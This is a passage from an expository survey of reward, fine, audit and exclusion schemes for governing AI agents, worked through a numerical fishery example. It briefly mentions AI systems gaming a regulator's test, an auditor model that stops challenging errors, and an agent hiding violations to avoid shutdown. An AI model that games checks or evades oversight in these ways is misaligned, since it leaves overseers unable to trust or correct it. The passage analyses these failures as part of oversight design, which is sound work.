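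The administrative work also depends on how many agents comply. If 95 of the 100 agents comply, the designer pays about 22 clean-audit rewards per period under a reward scheme, but would collect only about 3 fines under a penalty scheme. Wittman's criterion is to use rewards when fewer than half of the agents will comply and penalties otherwise, assuming error-free enforcement and equal handling costs. In the fishery, the threshold is about 54%, because the designer would also fine some compliant agents by mistake.

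The members could fund the rewards themselves. If 100 compliant members share the bill equally, each pays and receives about 10 per period on average. A violator pays its share and receives nothing, but its violation slightly reduces the bill and therefore its share, so the reward must rise from 43.5 to about 43.9 to maintain the same incentive to comply. Self-funding removes the need for outside money, but the designer must collect from agents that may be unable or unwilling to pay, a problem that externally funded rewards avoid.

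A designer may plan for a majority of violators, even when a larger reward would win them over, because they may not want everyone to comply or may not know who can. In an example from De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), a penalty for not composing songs would punish everyone without the talent, whereas a reward encourages those who have it. A platform that wants agents to find and report security flaws is in a similar position. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also favour rewards when a few must carry a much larger burden than the rest. If the fishery needed three boats to stay in harbour so that a spawning ground could recover, a reward would compensate their deployers, while a fine for leaving harbour would only make them poorer.

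Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest consider penalties superior in simple settings, where everyone faces similar costs and the designer knows those costs. The running case is such a setting, so their argument counts against rewards there unless the agents have nothing to forfeit. The argument is mostly theoretical, and they acknowledged in 2017 that most of the effects they describe had not been tested empirically.

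### Paying developers for ethical alignment

A reward can also go to the developer, before an agent enters the fishery. *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) models a user who pays a developer to align an AI system with ethical objectives. The developer chooses high or low alignment, and high alignment takes more effort. If the user can observe the choice, they can require high alignment in the contract and pay a fixed fee that covers the effort and whatever the developer could have earned elsewhere.

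If the user cannot observe the level of alignment the developer chooses, the developer's pay has to depend on results. Suppose the system yields a benefit of either 100 or 40. High alignment gives an 80% chance of 100 and costs the developer 20, while low alignment gives a 50% chance and costs 8. The developer could earn 10 elsewhere. If the user can observe alignment, the user pays 30 for high alignment, expects a benefit of 88 and keeps 58. If not, the user can give the developer the whole benefit in return for a fixed price of 58. The developer then expects to earn 88 − 58 − 20 = 10 with high alignment and 70 − 58 − 8 = 4 with low, so it chooses high, and the user still gets 58.

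Yoo and Giannetti prove that this works in general if the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average earnings. A developer that dislikes risk would want extra pay for bearing it. The developer also needs reserves, because in the example it loses 18 whenever the benefit is 40, even before counting its effort.

The model assumes that higher alignment benefits the user who pays for it. That may be true of a chatbot that gives its user honest advice, but a fishing agent that overfishes benefits its deployer and harms the other boats. If the deployer paid the developer according to profit, it would be rewarding violations. Payment for complying with rules that protect third parties has to come from someone who wants those rules followed.

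### Rewards as prizes

A fixed reward gives nobody a reason to do better than the rule requires. To provide one, *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating regulation as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses. The bidders are companies that want to deploy AI models, and each company's bid is the money it spends on making its model more compliant.

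The regulator announces a minimum compliance score, which costs c to reach, and prohibits developers from deploying any model that scores lower. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. The other developer may still deploy its model.

The threshold is a bar on entry and the premium is the reward. If there were only a threshold, every company that took part would spend exactly c, and a company that valued deployment at less than c would stay out. The premium makes extra spending worthwhile. Let m be the value of the premium to a company, and F(m) the share of its rivals that value the premium less than it does. At the Nash equilibrium, the company spends

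c + m × F(m) − (the area under F between 0 and m).

If premium values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this comes to c + m². A company that values the premium at 0.4 spends 0.16 above the minimum and wins 80% of the time, so it gains 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16 on average. If it spent 0.25 extra, it would always win but gain only 0.15. If it spent 0.09 extra, it would win 60% of the time and also gain 0.15 on average.

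Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%. They calculated these gains from assumed distributions of how much companies value deployment and the premium, and did not observe them in practice. Participation hardly changes when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to meet, because almost every company takes part in the first case and almost none in the second, with or without the premium.

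The baseline was a threshold with no reward, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of holding an auction. The regulator could use the same budget to give every approved company half a premium. In the example above, the company would gain 0.20 from that, compared with 0.16 from the contest, so a flat payment should attract at least as many participants. The contest's advantage over a flat payment is that it induces companies to exceed the minimum. This advantage could disappear if the companies colluded and all spent c, because the regulator would have no ranking on which to base the premium.

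The design also assumes that better compliance always costs more and that the regulator can measure it accurately. Bornstein and colleagues tested the cost assumption by training image classifiers on data with different shares of a minority group. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4, so fairness improved with spending on data. They leave accurate measurement to future work, but suggest that regulators test the models directly and use audits and the threat of legal action to keep companies truthful. Until someone solves that problem, a company could win the premium by training its model to do well on the regulator's test.

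## Penalising violations

### The rational offender

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a calculation. An offender weighs the gain from breaking the law against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment, and offends if the gain is larger. The calculation does not depend on the offender's character, which makes it easy to apply to software. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a starting point for training language models.

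If the loss from being flagged is a fine F, then in the fishery 0.23F must at least equal the gain of 10 from violating, so F must be at least about 43.5. At that level, violation and compliance both pay 11.13 per period, because fines take an average of 10.87 from a violator and 0.87 from a compliant agent who is sometimes falsely flagged. Any higher fine makes compliance the better choice.

The fine is the same size as the smallest sufficient reward, but the designer collects 87 per period instead of paying 100 compliant agents 1,000 for clean audits. All of the 87 comes from agents that kept the rule. Each of them still earns much more than the 4 available outside, so the fine satisfies the participation constraint.

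People do not always treat a fine as a cost to weigh, and some fines have increased violations. The fishing agents, however, are assumed to respond to payoffs.

### High fines and rare audits

Becker also argued that fines are a cheaper deterrent than detection. An audit uses an inspector's time, whereas a fine only transfers money. A designer can therefore save resources by auditing rarely and raising the fine to compensate.

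| Audit rate | Smallest sufficient fine | Cost of audits per period | Compliant agent's chance of a fine | Compliant agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43.5 | 50 | 2% | 0.87 |
| 5% | 217 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 1,087 | 2 | 0.08% | 0.87 |

The last column stays the same because rarer audits also produce fewer false flags. Based on these averages, the designer should choose the bottom row or audit even less often.

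The averages don't show how much a mistaken fine harms the agent's deployer. A fine of 1,087 is about 90 periods' earnings for a compliant agent, and one of the 100 would receive it by mistake every 12 or 13 periods. A large company could absorb the fine, but a deployer with a single boat would probably go bankrupt, and a risk-averse deployer might stay out of the fishery.

Wrongful fines are a bigger obstacle if they stay as frequent when audits become rarer. Suppose a faulty always-on sensor keeps the false-flag rate at 2% while the designer cuts inspections, which lowers the detection rate. At a detection rate of 5%, the fine must be 333 to deter violations, and a compliant agent loses 6.7 per period on average. Below 4.5%, the required fine costs a compliant agent more than 8 per period on average, so the agent does better to leave.

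High fines also encourage bribery. A violator facing a fine of 43.5 would pay an inspector up to that amount to ignore the violation, and one facing 1,087 would pay up to 25 times as much. As Agarwal and colleagues recount, Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 to pay enforcers enough to make accepting a bribe irrational. The designer would have to add that pay to the cost of each audit, which reduces the saving from auditing rarely.

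A designer that charges the maximum fine for every offence gives agents no reason to prefer a minor violation to a grave one. Suppose fishing in a spawning ground does more harm than exceeding the quota, and one unusual agent would gain 24 from fishing there and 20 from exceeding the quota. If both carry a fine of 65.2, either violation raises the agent's expected losses by 15. It nets 9 from the spawning ground and 5 from the quota, so it chooses the spawning ground. If the designer lowers the fine for exceeding the quota to 43.5, that violation nets 10, and the agent switches to it. The lower fine still deters ordinary agents, which gain 10 from exceeding the quota. Economists call this effect of graded penalties marginal deterrence.

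Recent theory does not yet cover all these complications together. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives the best audit policies for a designer that expects agents to settle on the equilibrium worst for the designer, but leaves imperfect verification and richer penalties to future work.

### When an agent has little to lose

A fine deters only up to the amount the designer can collect. An agent with 20 units will treat a fine of 43.5, or 1,087, as a fine of 20. The difference between the detection rate and the false-flag rate must then be 10/20, or 0.50. Each audit contributes 0.92 to that difference, so the audit rate must rise from 25% to about 54%. At 2 units per audit, the cost of auditing 100 agents rises from 50 to 109 per period.

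An agent with less than 10.9 to lose has a reason to violate even if the designer audits it in every period. A deployer can deliberately create this situation by withdrawing the agent's earnings as soon as they arrive.

Limited liability also leaves no room for graded fines when too few agents are audited. Suppose an ordinary agent gains 15 from fishing in the spawning ground and has 20 to lose. To deter this violation, the designer must fine the agent the full 20 and audit 82% of agents. It can then charge a smaller fine of 13.3 for exceeding the quota, which is a less serious violation. If it audits only 54% of agents, it needs the full 20 to deter them from exceeding the quota and cannot set a higher fine for fishing in the spawning ground.

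Even a fine large enough to deter cheating may work only once, because an agent that has just lost its last 20 units has nothing left to lose in the next period. The designer must then either stop it from fishing until it has rebuilt its balance or accept that it will probably cheat.

### Deposits, insurance and deployer liability

If the designer requires each agent to post a deposit of 43.5 and immediately replace any part it forfeits, the designer can always collect the fine and keep the audit rate at 25%. Someone other than the designer should hold the forfeited money, because otherwise the designer earns 43.5 from every false flag.

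A deposit has a cost even for an agent that never forfeits it. With a discount factor of 0.9, tying up 43.5 units costs about 4.3 per period. Wrongful fines cost another 0.87 on average, so the value of membership falls from 12 to about 6.8, which is still better than the 4 available outside. The designer can follow Becker's advice to raise fines and audit less only up to a point, because a deposit of more than about 71 would drive compliant agents out. The audit rate therefore cannot fall below about 15%.

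Poorer deployers pay more for the same deposit. A deployer that can raise money at 5% per period pays 2.2 to fund it, while one that borrows at 20% pays 8.7 and does better outside the fishery. The break-even rate is about 16%. Deposits therefore keep out some deployers that would have followed the rule but are short of money.

The designer could let newcomers build up the deposit from their earnings and audit them more often while they do. A newcomer would still need a deposit of about 11 units on the first day, when the designer would have to audit it in every period. The audit rate could fall to 54% when the deposit reached 20 units, and to 25% at 43.5 units. This moves part of the cost from the newcomer to the designer.

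Insurance can also guarantee payment, but it may remove the deterrent. If an insurer pays every fine for a flat premium, a violation costs the agent nothing extra and earns it 10. To preserve the deterrent, the insurer must charge according to conduct, which requires it to monitor agents itself or react to their flags. For example, it could pay the fine of 43.5 and then permanently raise that agent's premium by about 4.8 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the increases have a present value of 43.5, so the agent bears the full fine without ever needing that much at once.

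The insurer can recover the money only while the agent stays. After one increase the agent earns about 7.2 per period, and after a second it would earn 2.3 and leave. The insurer would then lose the remaining payments, so it would probably refuse cover to any agent with a record.

Making deployers liable gives the designer access to more money. A deployer with ten boats that each have 20 units can pay a fine of 43.5. But if it puts each boat into a separate company with 20 units, the designer needs a guarantee from the parent company. A deployer with one boat has no parent company to provide one. Ten small deployers could guarantee each other's fines, and the designer would then receive the full 43.5. But the violator would still lose only its own 20, with the others paying the rest, so the guarantee deters violations only if the group chooses its members carefully or makes violators repay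 the other members.

### What a penalty means for software

The fishery calculations assume that an agent changes its behaviour when its deployer loses money. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt gives two reasons to doubt that penalties designed for people will work on software.

Software may have no self-interest for a penalty to act on. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers choose. A developer might be able to make an agent care about money, but Kolt thinks this could make matters worse. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that an agent with its own resources to protect would have conflicts of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law, the body of law on acting for others, exists largely to solve such conflicts.

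Oliver's objection also applies to the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose, in which AIs would hold money that they could lose. Such a corporation would be easier to punish, but it might also put its own balance ahead of its customers' interests. Which effect is larger depends on whether the AI would have pursued resources anyway, as Arbel and colleagues expect.

Switching an agent off raises a similar difficulty. If the deployer can start an identical copy, shutdown only delays the deployer briefly and does not change how the agent behaves. Shutdown can deter the agent itself only if its goals or training lead it to avoid being off, for example because it could not finish its task. An agent with that tendency might also hide violations from whoever controls the switch.

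Kolt's second reason is that penalties address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation, where punishment would not supply the knowledge the agent lacks.

A fine may still lead the deployer to fix the problem, but it has to be higher than the fine that deters deliberate violations. Suppose a boat's faulty scale makes it exceed the quota by accident in 5% of periods, and a better scale costs 0.5 per period. Each accident earns the deployer 10 and adds 0.23F to its expected fines. At a fine of 43.5 these cancel out, so the deployer has no reason to buy the better scale. The scale is worth buying only if 0.05 × (0.23F − 10) exceeds 0.5, which requires a fine above 87. At that fine, a compliant agent would lose about 1.7 per period to false flags.

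Kolt's objections apply most strongly to external penalties that the agent is not designed to take into account. Developers can avoid this problem by building penalties into how an agent plans or by applying them while it learns.

### Penalties in planning

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner that counts penalties before the agent acts. A person writes the rules in the formal language AOPL-P and assigns penalty points to each. A program translates the rules for a solver, which searches for the best plan that reaches the agent's goal. For each plan, the solver can list which rules the agent would break, at which step, and the penalty for each violation.

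The main example is a self-driving car in a small grid of streets. Where the speed limit is below 55 mph, the car receives 1 penalty point for driving more than 5 but less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more over. It receives 2 points for rolling through a stop sign and 3 for entering a closed street or running a red light. If one action breaks two rules, the points add up.

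The person in charge also decides whether the trip is an emergency. The solver normally minimises penalty points first and travel time second, but it reverses this order in an emergency. On one trip, the normal plan incurred no points and took 67 units of time. The emergency plan took 30 units of time but incurred 15 points, because it involved entering a closed street and breaking the speed limit on every stretch.

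This arrangement handles cases where breaking a rule is better than following it. A hard block would stop a boat from crossing a closed spawning ground to reach a sinking vessel, but a planner of this kind can accept the penalty and record the broken rule. The arrangement is also extreme, because an emergency planner will accept any number of penalty points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore assign a 50-point penalty to breaking rules that protect pedestrians and children on school buses, and forbid any plan that incurs it. They also suggest setting a deadline and having the solver find the plan with the fewest penalty points that meets the deadline.

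In tests, the ban worked as intended. The new planner stopped at a crossing while people were on it, whereas an older planner by Harders and Inclezan, which chose the shortest plan in emergencies and ignored the rules, drove through. But the new planner approached the crossing at 85 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. The penalty is 3 points for any speed at least 20 mph over the limit, and all speeds above 55 mph count as equally quick, so the scoring did not favour 65 mph over 85 mph. Marginal deterrence was lost again because the penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit.

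The planner takes longer when it has more speeds to choose from. It needed about 4 to 5 seconds per trip with six possible speeds and 12 to 19 seconds with eleven, while the older planner usually needed about one second. Someone must also write every rule by hand and decide how bad each violation is. Tummala and Inclezan leave those decisions to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

The planner counts an internal penalty in full whether or not the violation is detected. In the fishery, any internal penalty above 10 would be enough, compared with an external fine of 43.5. However, the deployer has to install the penalty, and could leave it out or declare every trip an emergency. Unless the designer can inspect the planner, the designer still needs the external fine to give the deployer a reason to keep the internal penalty.

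### Penalties in training

Many agents learn their behaviour instead of searching through explicit plans, so their developers have to apply penalties during training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions from stated rules, to detect violations. The agent played a version of Pac-Man where eating ghosts earned points but broke a rule of "benevolence". After each move, the prover checked whether the rules prohibited it, and the agent received a penalty if they did.

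Neufeld reports that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. This does not necessarily contradict the idea of a minimum fine, because the agent learned about compliance and points as separate objectives. One of the two training methods ranked compliance first, so even a tiny punishment outweighed any number of points. The prover also checked every move, so violations could not go undetected. Outside a game, developers can rarely state an ethical rule precisely enough for such a check.

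Agarwal and colleagues study the harder case in which another model does the monitoring and learns at the same time. A "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" decides which answers to challenge. Their condition for deterrence has the same form as the fishery's:

audit rate × (true-flag rate − false-flag rate) × penalty gap > gain from misconduct

The two flag rates apply to answers the auditor has challenged. The penalty gap is the solver's reward for a good verdict minus its reward for a bad one. Misconduct here means behaviour that training has made attractive, such as giving a confident wrong answer. The condition does not require the model to think about punishment.

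The auditor also has incentives. Suppose it earns 10 for catching a violator, spends 1 on every audit and loses another 5 if the audited agent had complied. Auditing is worthwhile only while fewer than 60% of agents comply. Above that rate, the auditor does better to stop, like the token-paid monitors that Alechina and colleagues describe. If verdicts are always correct, the equilibrium is 60% compliance and an audit rate of 10/F, where F is the fine. Doubling the fine from 40 to 80 halves the audit rate from 25% to 12.5%, but compliance stays at 60%. A larger penalty saves on audits, as Becker argued, but does not increase compliance when the auditor responds in this way. The fishery avoids this problem only because its designer keeps auditing a quarter of agents even when the audits find almost no violations.

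Learning agents also tend not to settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues change the penalties during training. They tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail or declined to challenge the program. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was correct.

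A controller chose among eight sets of rewards and penalties. The default set charged the solver 1 point when the auditor caught a faulty program. A strict set charged 1.8, a lenient one charged 0.4, and others changed the reward for declining or the auditor's pay. Each of the 80 rounds had the same steps:

1. The controller picked a set, favouring those with good recent results but sometimes trying others.
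2. The solver trained under that set, followed by the auditor.
3. The experimenters tested both on separate problems and scored the results. A correct, unchallenged program earned 1, a caught error 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1.
4. The controller used the score to update its estimate for the set it had picked.

At the start, the solver submitted wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations, in 61.9% of attempts at the validation problems. With adaptive penalties, the rate fell to 28.6%. It ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone, so the rate with adaptive penalties was 52% lower than the best of these baselines. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.8% with adaptive penalties and 84% for a model trained with simple fixed rewards,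 a reduction of 32%.

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive model solved fewer problems overall than the one with simple fixed rewards, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the experimenters' own scale. But it chose sensibly what to decline. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it got 99% of the LiveCodeBench problems it would have skipped wrong, compared with 85% of all problems. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining did much worse, refusing 97.5% of the validation problems.

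The experimenters ran each method only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. The controller also did not find a clearly best set of penalties, since its final estimates for the eight sets ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28. A judge of ethical conduct would also make more mistakes than a test of whether a program works.

The fixed default penalties failed because the auditor had less to gain from challenging the solver as the solver improved. Midway through training, the auditor declined to challenge 99.7% of the time, and errors passed unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, sending a more reliable judge every challenged answer and a random share of the unchallenged ones, and penalising both solver and auditor for errors that the auditor missed. In the fishery, random review of 5% of agents would deter violations even if the auditor stopped challenging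 anyone, provided the judge was as accurate as the current audits and the fine was at least 217.

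## Excluding violators from a scarce benefit

A fine takes money that an agent already has, whereas exclusion takes what it would have earned later. Exclusion therefore works even on an agent with no money, but the agent cannot lose more than its access to the benefit is worth. We assume for now that an excluded agent gets none of the benefit and cannot return under a new identity.

### What a place in the fishery is worth

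Suppose a flag in one period costs an agent its licence from the next period onwards, permanently. The deterrent follows in five steps:

1. Outside the fishery, the agent earns 4 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.
2. Let W be the value of membership to an agent that always complies. It earns 12 now. In the next period it is still a member with probability 0.98 and outside with probability 0.02, so W = 12 + 0.9 × (0.98 × W + 0.02 × 40). This gives W ≈ 107.8.
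3. Exclusion therefore costs a member 107.8 − 40 = 67.8.
4. A violation raises the chance of a flag from 0.02 to 0.25, and the loss starts one period later. The expected loss from violating is 0.9 × 0.23 × 67.8 ≈ 14.0.
5. The gain from violation is only 10, so the agent complies.

In symbols, permanent exclusion deters a violation when

δ × (p − q) × (v − u) / (1 − δ × (1 − q)) ≥ g.

An agent that broke the rule in every period until its exclusion would also do worse than a compliant one, with a total value of about 95.4 compared with 107.8.

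False flags weaken exclusion in two ways. Without them, a place would be worth 80 more than the outside option and the deterrent would be 18. False flags reduce the difference between p and q, which lowers the deterrent to about 16.6. They also make a place worth less, because an agent may lose it by mistake, and this lowers the deterrent further to 14.0.

The margin above 10 is modest. Changing one value at a time while keeping the others as in the running case shows where permanent exclusion stops working.

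| Quantity | Running case | Permanent exclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of access per period (v) | 12 | below 9.7 |
| Outside option per period (u) | 4 | above 6.3 |
| Discount factor (δ) | 0.9 | below 0.86 |
| False-flag rate (q), with p fixed | 0.02 | above 0.049 |
| Audit rate, which sets both p and q | 25% | below 17% |

A designer whose fine is too small can raise it, up to the most the agent can pay. If the false-flag rate rose to 5%, a fine of 50 would be enough. Permanent exclusion would be too weak at that error rate and can't be lengthened, so the designer would have to audit more, make fewer mistakes or make membership more valuable.

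### How long a suspension has to last

Permanent exclusion also removes compliant agents. At a false-flag rate of 0.02 per period, about a third of them are excluded within 20 periods (1 − 0.98^20) and nearly two thirds within 50. The designer could replace them, but a deployer that followed the rule would still have lost its licence permanently.

Suspension lets them back in. Suppose a flagged agent stays out for T periods and then returns as a full member. Let L be its loss from a flag. A member that never faced a wrongful suspension would have a place worth 120. The risk of one reduces this to W = 120 − 0.18 × L, because each period carries a 2% chance of losing L from the next period. After T periods the agent has its place back, so its loss is only a fraction 1 − 0.9^T of what permanent exclusion from the same place would cost:

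L = (1 − 0.9^T) × (W − 40).

The deterrent, 0.9 × 0.23 × L, must be at least 10, so L must be at least 48.3. That minimum is the smallest sufficient fine, 43.5, divided by 0.9, because a suspension starts a period later than a fine. Solving the two equations for T gives 10.7, so the shortest sufficient suspension is 11 periods.

| Suspension | Loss from a flag | Deterrent | Compliant agent's time suspended |
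|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 30.5 | 6.3 | 9% |
| 10 periods | 46.6 | 9.7 | 17% |
| 11 periods | 48.9 | 10.1 | 18% |
| 20 periods | 60.7 | 12.6 | 29% |
| Permanent | 67.8 | 14.0 | all, eventually |

The last column follows from the false-flag rate. A compliant agent fishes for 50 periods on average before a wrongful flag and then sits out 11, so it is suspended for 11 periods in every 61. That is a heavy loss for an agent that never breaks the rule, but a shorter suspension would not deter violation. A designer who is unsure about the gain from violation may still want a longer suspension, since 20 periods would deter violations that gain up to 12.6.

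*Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) describes the same trade-off for websites where users rate each other. Punishment must be strong enough to deter, but mistaken reports make severe punishment wasteful, so the paper considers shorter punishments. If reports are wrong with probability ε in either direction, the incentive to cooperate is proportional to 1 − 2ε, which equals p − q when p = 1 − ε and q = ε.

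A designer might prefer to warn violators before excluding them. *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) models a website where clients pay workers in advance, so a worker can take the money and do nothing. Each worker's reputation score rises by one after a good report and falls by one after a bad one. If the score is already at a threshold h, another bad report drops it to zero. The website then isolates the worker for h periods, while the score climbs back one point at a time.

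If h is also the highest possible score, one bad report leads to isolation, as in the fishery. If the maximum is one point higher, the first bad report is only a warning. In the fishery, this would almost eliminate the deterrent for agents with a full score. A warned agent that then complies has only a 2% chance of another bad report before it regains a full score, so the warning reduces its expected payoff by at most 0.9 × 0.02 × 80, or about 1.4, and the deterrent would be 0.3. Even if the warning never expired and the next bad report led to permanent exclusion, the deterrent against a first violation would be only about 2.1. Warnings are suitable when violations are accidental or when detection is much better than in the fishery.

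Appeals are a better way to protect compliant agents if reviewers can tell wrongful flags from correct ones. Suppose an appeal takes place before the suspension starts and reverses half of the wrongful flags but none of the correct ones. The false-flag rate falls to 0.01, and a suspension of 9 periods is enough. A compliant agent then spends about 8% of its time suspended instead of 18%.

### What scarcity does

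Exclusion does not punish an agent that can get an equally good place the next day. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) builds a theory of unemployment on this point. In its model, employers cannot observe effort perfectly and dismiss any worker they catch shirking. If everyone could find another job immediately at the same wage, dismissal would be no punishment and all workers would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others. When all firms do so, the wage differences disappear, but higher wages reduce the number of jobs, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a punishment.

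Their no-shirking condition gives the lowest wage at which workers make an effort:

w ≥ z + e + (e / p) × (r + b / unemployment rate).

Here w is the wage, z is the unemployment benefit, and e is the cost of effort to the worker, which is also the gain from shirking. p is the rate at which employers catch a shirker, r is the interest rate, and b is the rate at which workers leave jobs for reasons unrelated to shirking. Suppose effort costs 10 a year, there is no unemployment benefit, employers take a year on average to catch a shirker, r is 0.05 and b is 0.1. The wage must then be at least 20.5 at 10% unemployment, 30.5 at 5% and 60.5 at 2%. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit.

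The fishery's condition has the same parts. The unemployment benefit corresponds to the outside option, and raising either weakens the threat. Employers in the model never dismiss an honest worker by mistake, but departures for other reasons also weaken the threat, much as false flags do, because a worker who expects to leave soon anyway has less to lose from dismissal.

Shapiro and Stiglitz also explain why willing people remain outside. An unemployed worker would take a job for less than the going wage, but a promise to work hard at that lower wage is not credible. The same happens if the fishery's licensed boats share a fixed total of 1,200 units per period and the gain from violation stays at 10. With 100 boats, each earns 12. With 123, each earns about 9.8, and permanent exclusion is still just enough to deter violations. If the designer admits a 124th, every boat has a reason to cheat,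 even though the new boat may be willing to keep the rule.

Without a limit on entry, boats that could earn 4 elsewhere would keep joining until there were 300 and each earned 4. This is Gordon's open-access fishery, in which entry eliminates the surplus. A boat excluded from it would lose nothing. A licensing scheme makes exclusion a meaningful threat by creating a surplus that members would lose if they were excluded.

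More scarcity allows shorter suspensions. If the designer licensed only 80 boats, each would earn 15, and a suspension of 7 periods would be enough. A compliant member would then spend about 12% of its time suspended instead of 18%, but 20 more boats would be permanently excluded. The better choice depends on whether the designer cares about the members or about everyone who could have been one.

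#### Who gets the empty place

If the designer leaves an excluded boat's place empty, the others share its catch. Each remaining boat gains about 0.12 per period in a fleet of 100, but 3 in a fleet of five sharing 60 units, which gives it a good reason to file a false report. The advertisers that Ye and Steinhardt simulated had a similar motive to report honest competitors.

The designer can instead give the place to another boat, so that no member profits from the removal. Since compliant boats are excluded 18% of the time, the designer could license 122 and expect about 100 to be fishing in any period. None of the catch would be wasted, and each active boat would still earn about 12.

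Readmitting suspended boats by lottery from a waiting list wastes more time than a fixed suspension that deters violations equally well. Workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model find new jobs at random, so some spells of unemployment are short and others very long. If boats returned at random like this, suspensions would have to average about 19 periods, and a compliant boat would spend 27% of its time suspended. Because agents discount the distant future, the deterrence added by long suspensions is much smaller than the deterrence lost through short ones.

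#### Other ways to make dismissal costly

Shapiro and Stiglitz considered performance bonds as an alternative to unemployment, but bonds, like deposits in the fishery, are costly and create an incentive for false accusations. They argue that pay that rises with seniority creates the same incentive, because the employer is tempted to dismiss workers just before the higher pay begins. A platform that promised agents better access after years of good conduct would face the same temptation. Akerlof and Katz found that, where explicit bonds are unavailable, paying a wage premium is often cheaper for a firm than accepting shirking early in the contract. This favours making a place in the fishery valuable from the first period.

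Dismissal can also hurt workers who must pay to move or whose skills are useful only in the old job. Excluding a software agent may cause a similar loss. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that ending an agent can discard learned strategies, knowledge of its context and plans in progress. If each exclusion destroyed 10 units' worth of such knowledge, a suspension of 8 periods would be enough in the fishery. But the paper also calls for ways to save an agent's accumulated state and move it elsewhere, and a deployer that can do this loses only the access.

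### When exclusion hurts the group

Fishing boats compete for a limited stock, so the others can manage if one is excluded. In other settings, members need each other. And if an agent breaks the rule by staying away from a shared task, excluding it from that task gives it what it wanted.

*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a simulated survival game. A group of 90 agents starts at the bottom of a pit with 60 levels and must defeat an enemy on each level to climb to the next. The enemies grow stronger as the group climbs. Thirty agents are selfless, 30 collective and 30 selfish.

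In each round of battle, an agent can fight, defend or cower. Cowering lets it recover some health and stamina while others fight or defend. After a victory, the group distributes weapons, shields and potions, but there are never enough for everyone. The agents elect a chair and vote on a rule requiring agents above a certain strength to fight or defend. An agent that disobeys can lose its share of the equipment for a number of levels. It can still fight, but it cannot acquire better weapons while the enemies get stronger.

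Blackledge and colleagues compared three ways to set the length of this exclusion:

- A fixed sanction lasts the same number of levels for every offence.
- A dynamic sanction becomes one level longer for agents in unusually good health and one level shorter for those in unusually bad health.
- A graduated sanction becomes one level longer with each repeated offence, up to a maximum.

They varied the length of exclusion from 0 to 10 levels, ran the simulation 30 times for each setting and recorded the average level the group reached. When sanctions continued after a change of chair, the best fixed length was 4 levels. Without exclusion, agents that cowered took equipment they did not use, and the group did about as badly with exclusions of 7 levels or more because too many members were unarmed. When a new chair cancelled existing sanctions, the best length was 2 levels, and long sanctions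 did less harm because agents rarely served them in full.

Dynamic sanctions improved results at short lengths, but the group still did badly when the starting length was too long. With graduated sanctions, results improved up to a maximum of about 5 levels and did not change beyond that. An agent had to offend repeatedly to receive a long sanction, and it could collect equipment in between. At the best length of about 4, all three methods worked equally well. The advantage of graduated sanctions is that the designer does not need to know the best length in advance.

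The experiment gives less evidence about deterrence than its title suggests. Blackledge and colleagues attribute most of their results to who held the weapons, and suggest only as a possibility that graduated sanctions made agents more willing to participate. A group could climb higher because the chair armed reliable fighters, even if no agent changed its behaviour to avoid a sanction. Gossip about other agents is also never false in the game.

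A small change to the fishery produces a similar pattern through deterrence alone. Suppose 100 compliant boats also look out for poachers, and each suspended boat lowers the earnings of every active boat by 0.05 per period. With 11-period suspensions, about 18 boats are absent, and the rest earn 11.1 per period instead of 12. This makes membership less valuable, so an 11-period suspension no longer deters violations. The shortest suspension that does is 17 periods, which keeps a quarter of the boats in harbour. Beyond 40 periods, so many boats are absent that membership is no longer valuable enough to protect. Repeatedly lengthening suspensions in response to violations would therefore eventually cause more violations.

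### Compute, accounts and data

An AI agent may depend on several kinds of access controlled by different parties. *Governing AI Economic Agency* (2026) describes the boundary around an economy as a set of separate gates that a regulator can each open or close according to an agent's properties. A designer could therefore stop an agent from trading but let it read prices. The exclusion condition applies to each gate, where v − u is the value that access through that gate adds.

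#### Compute budgets

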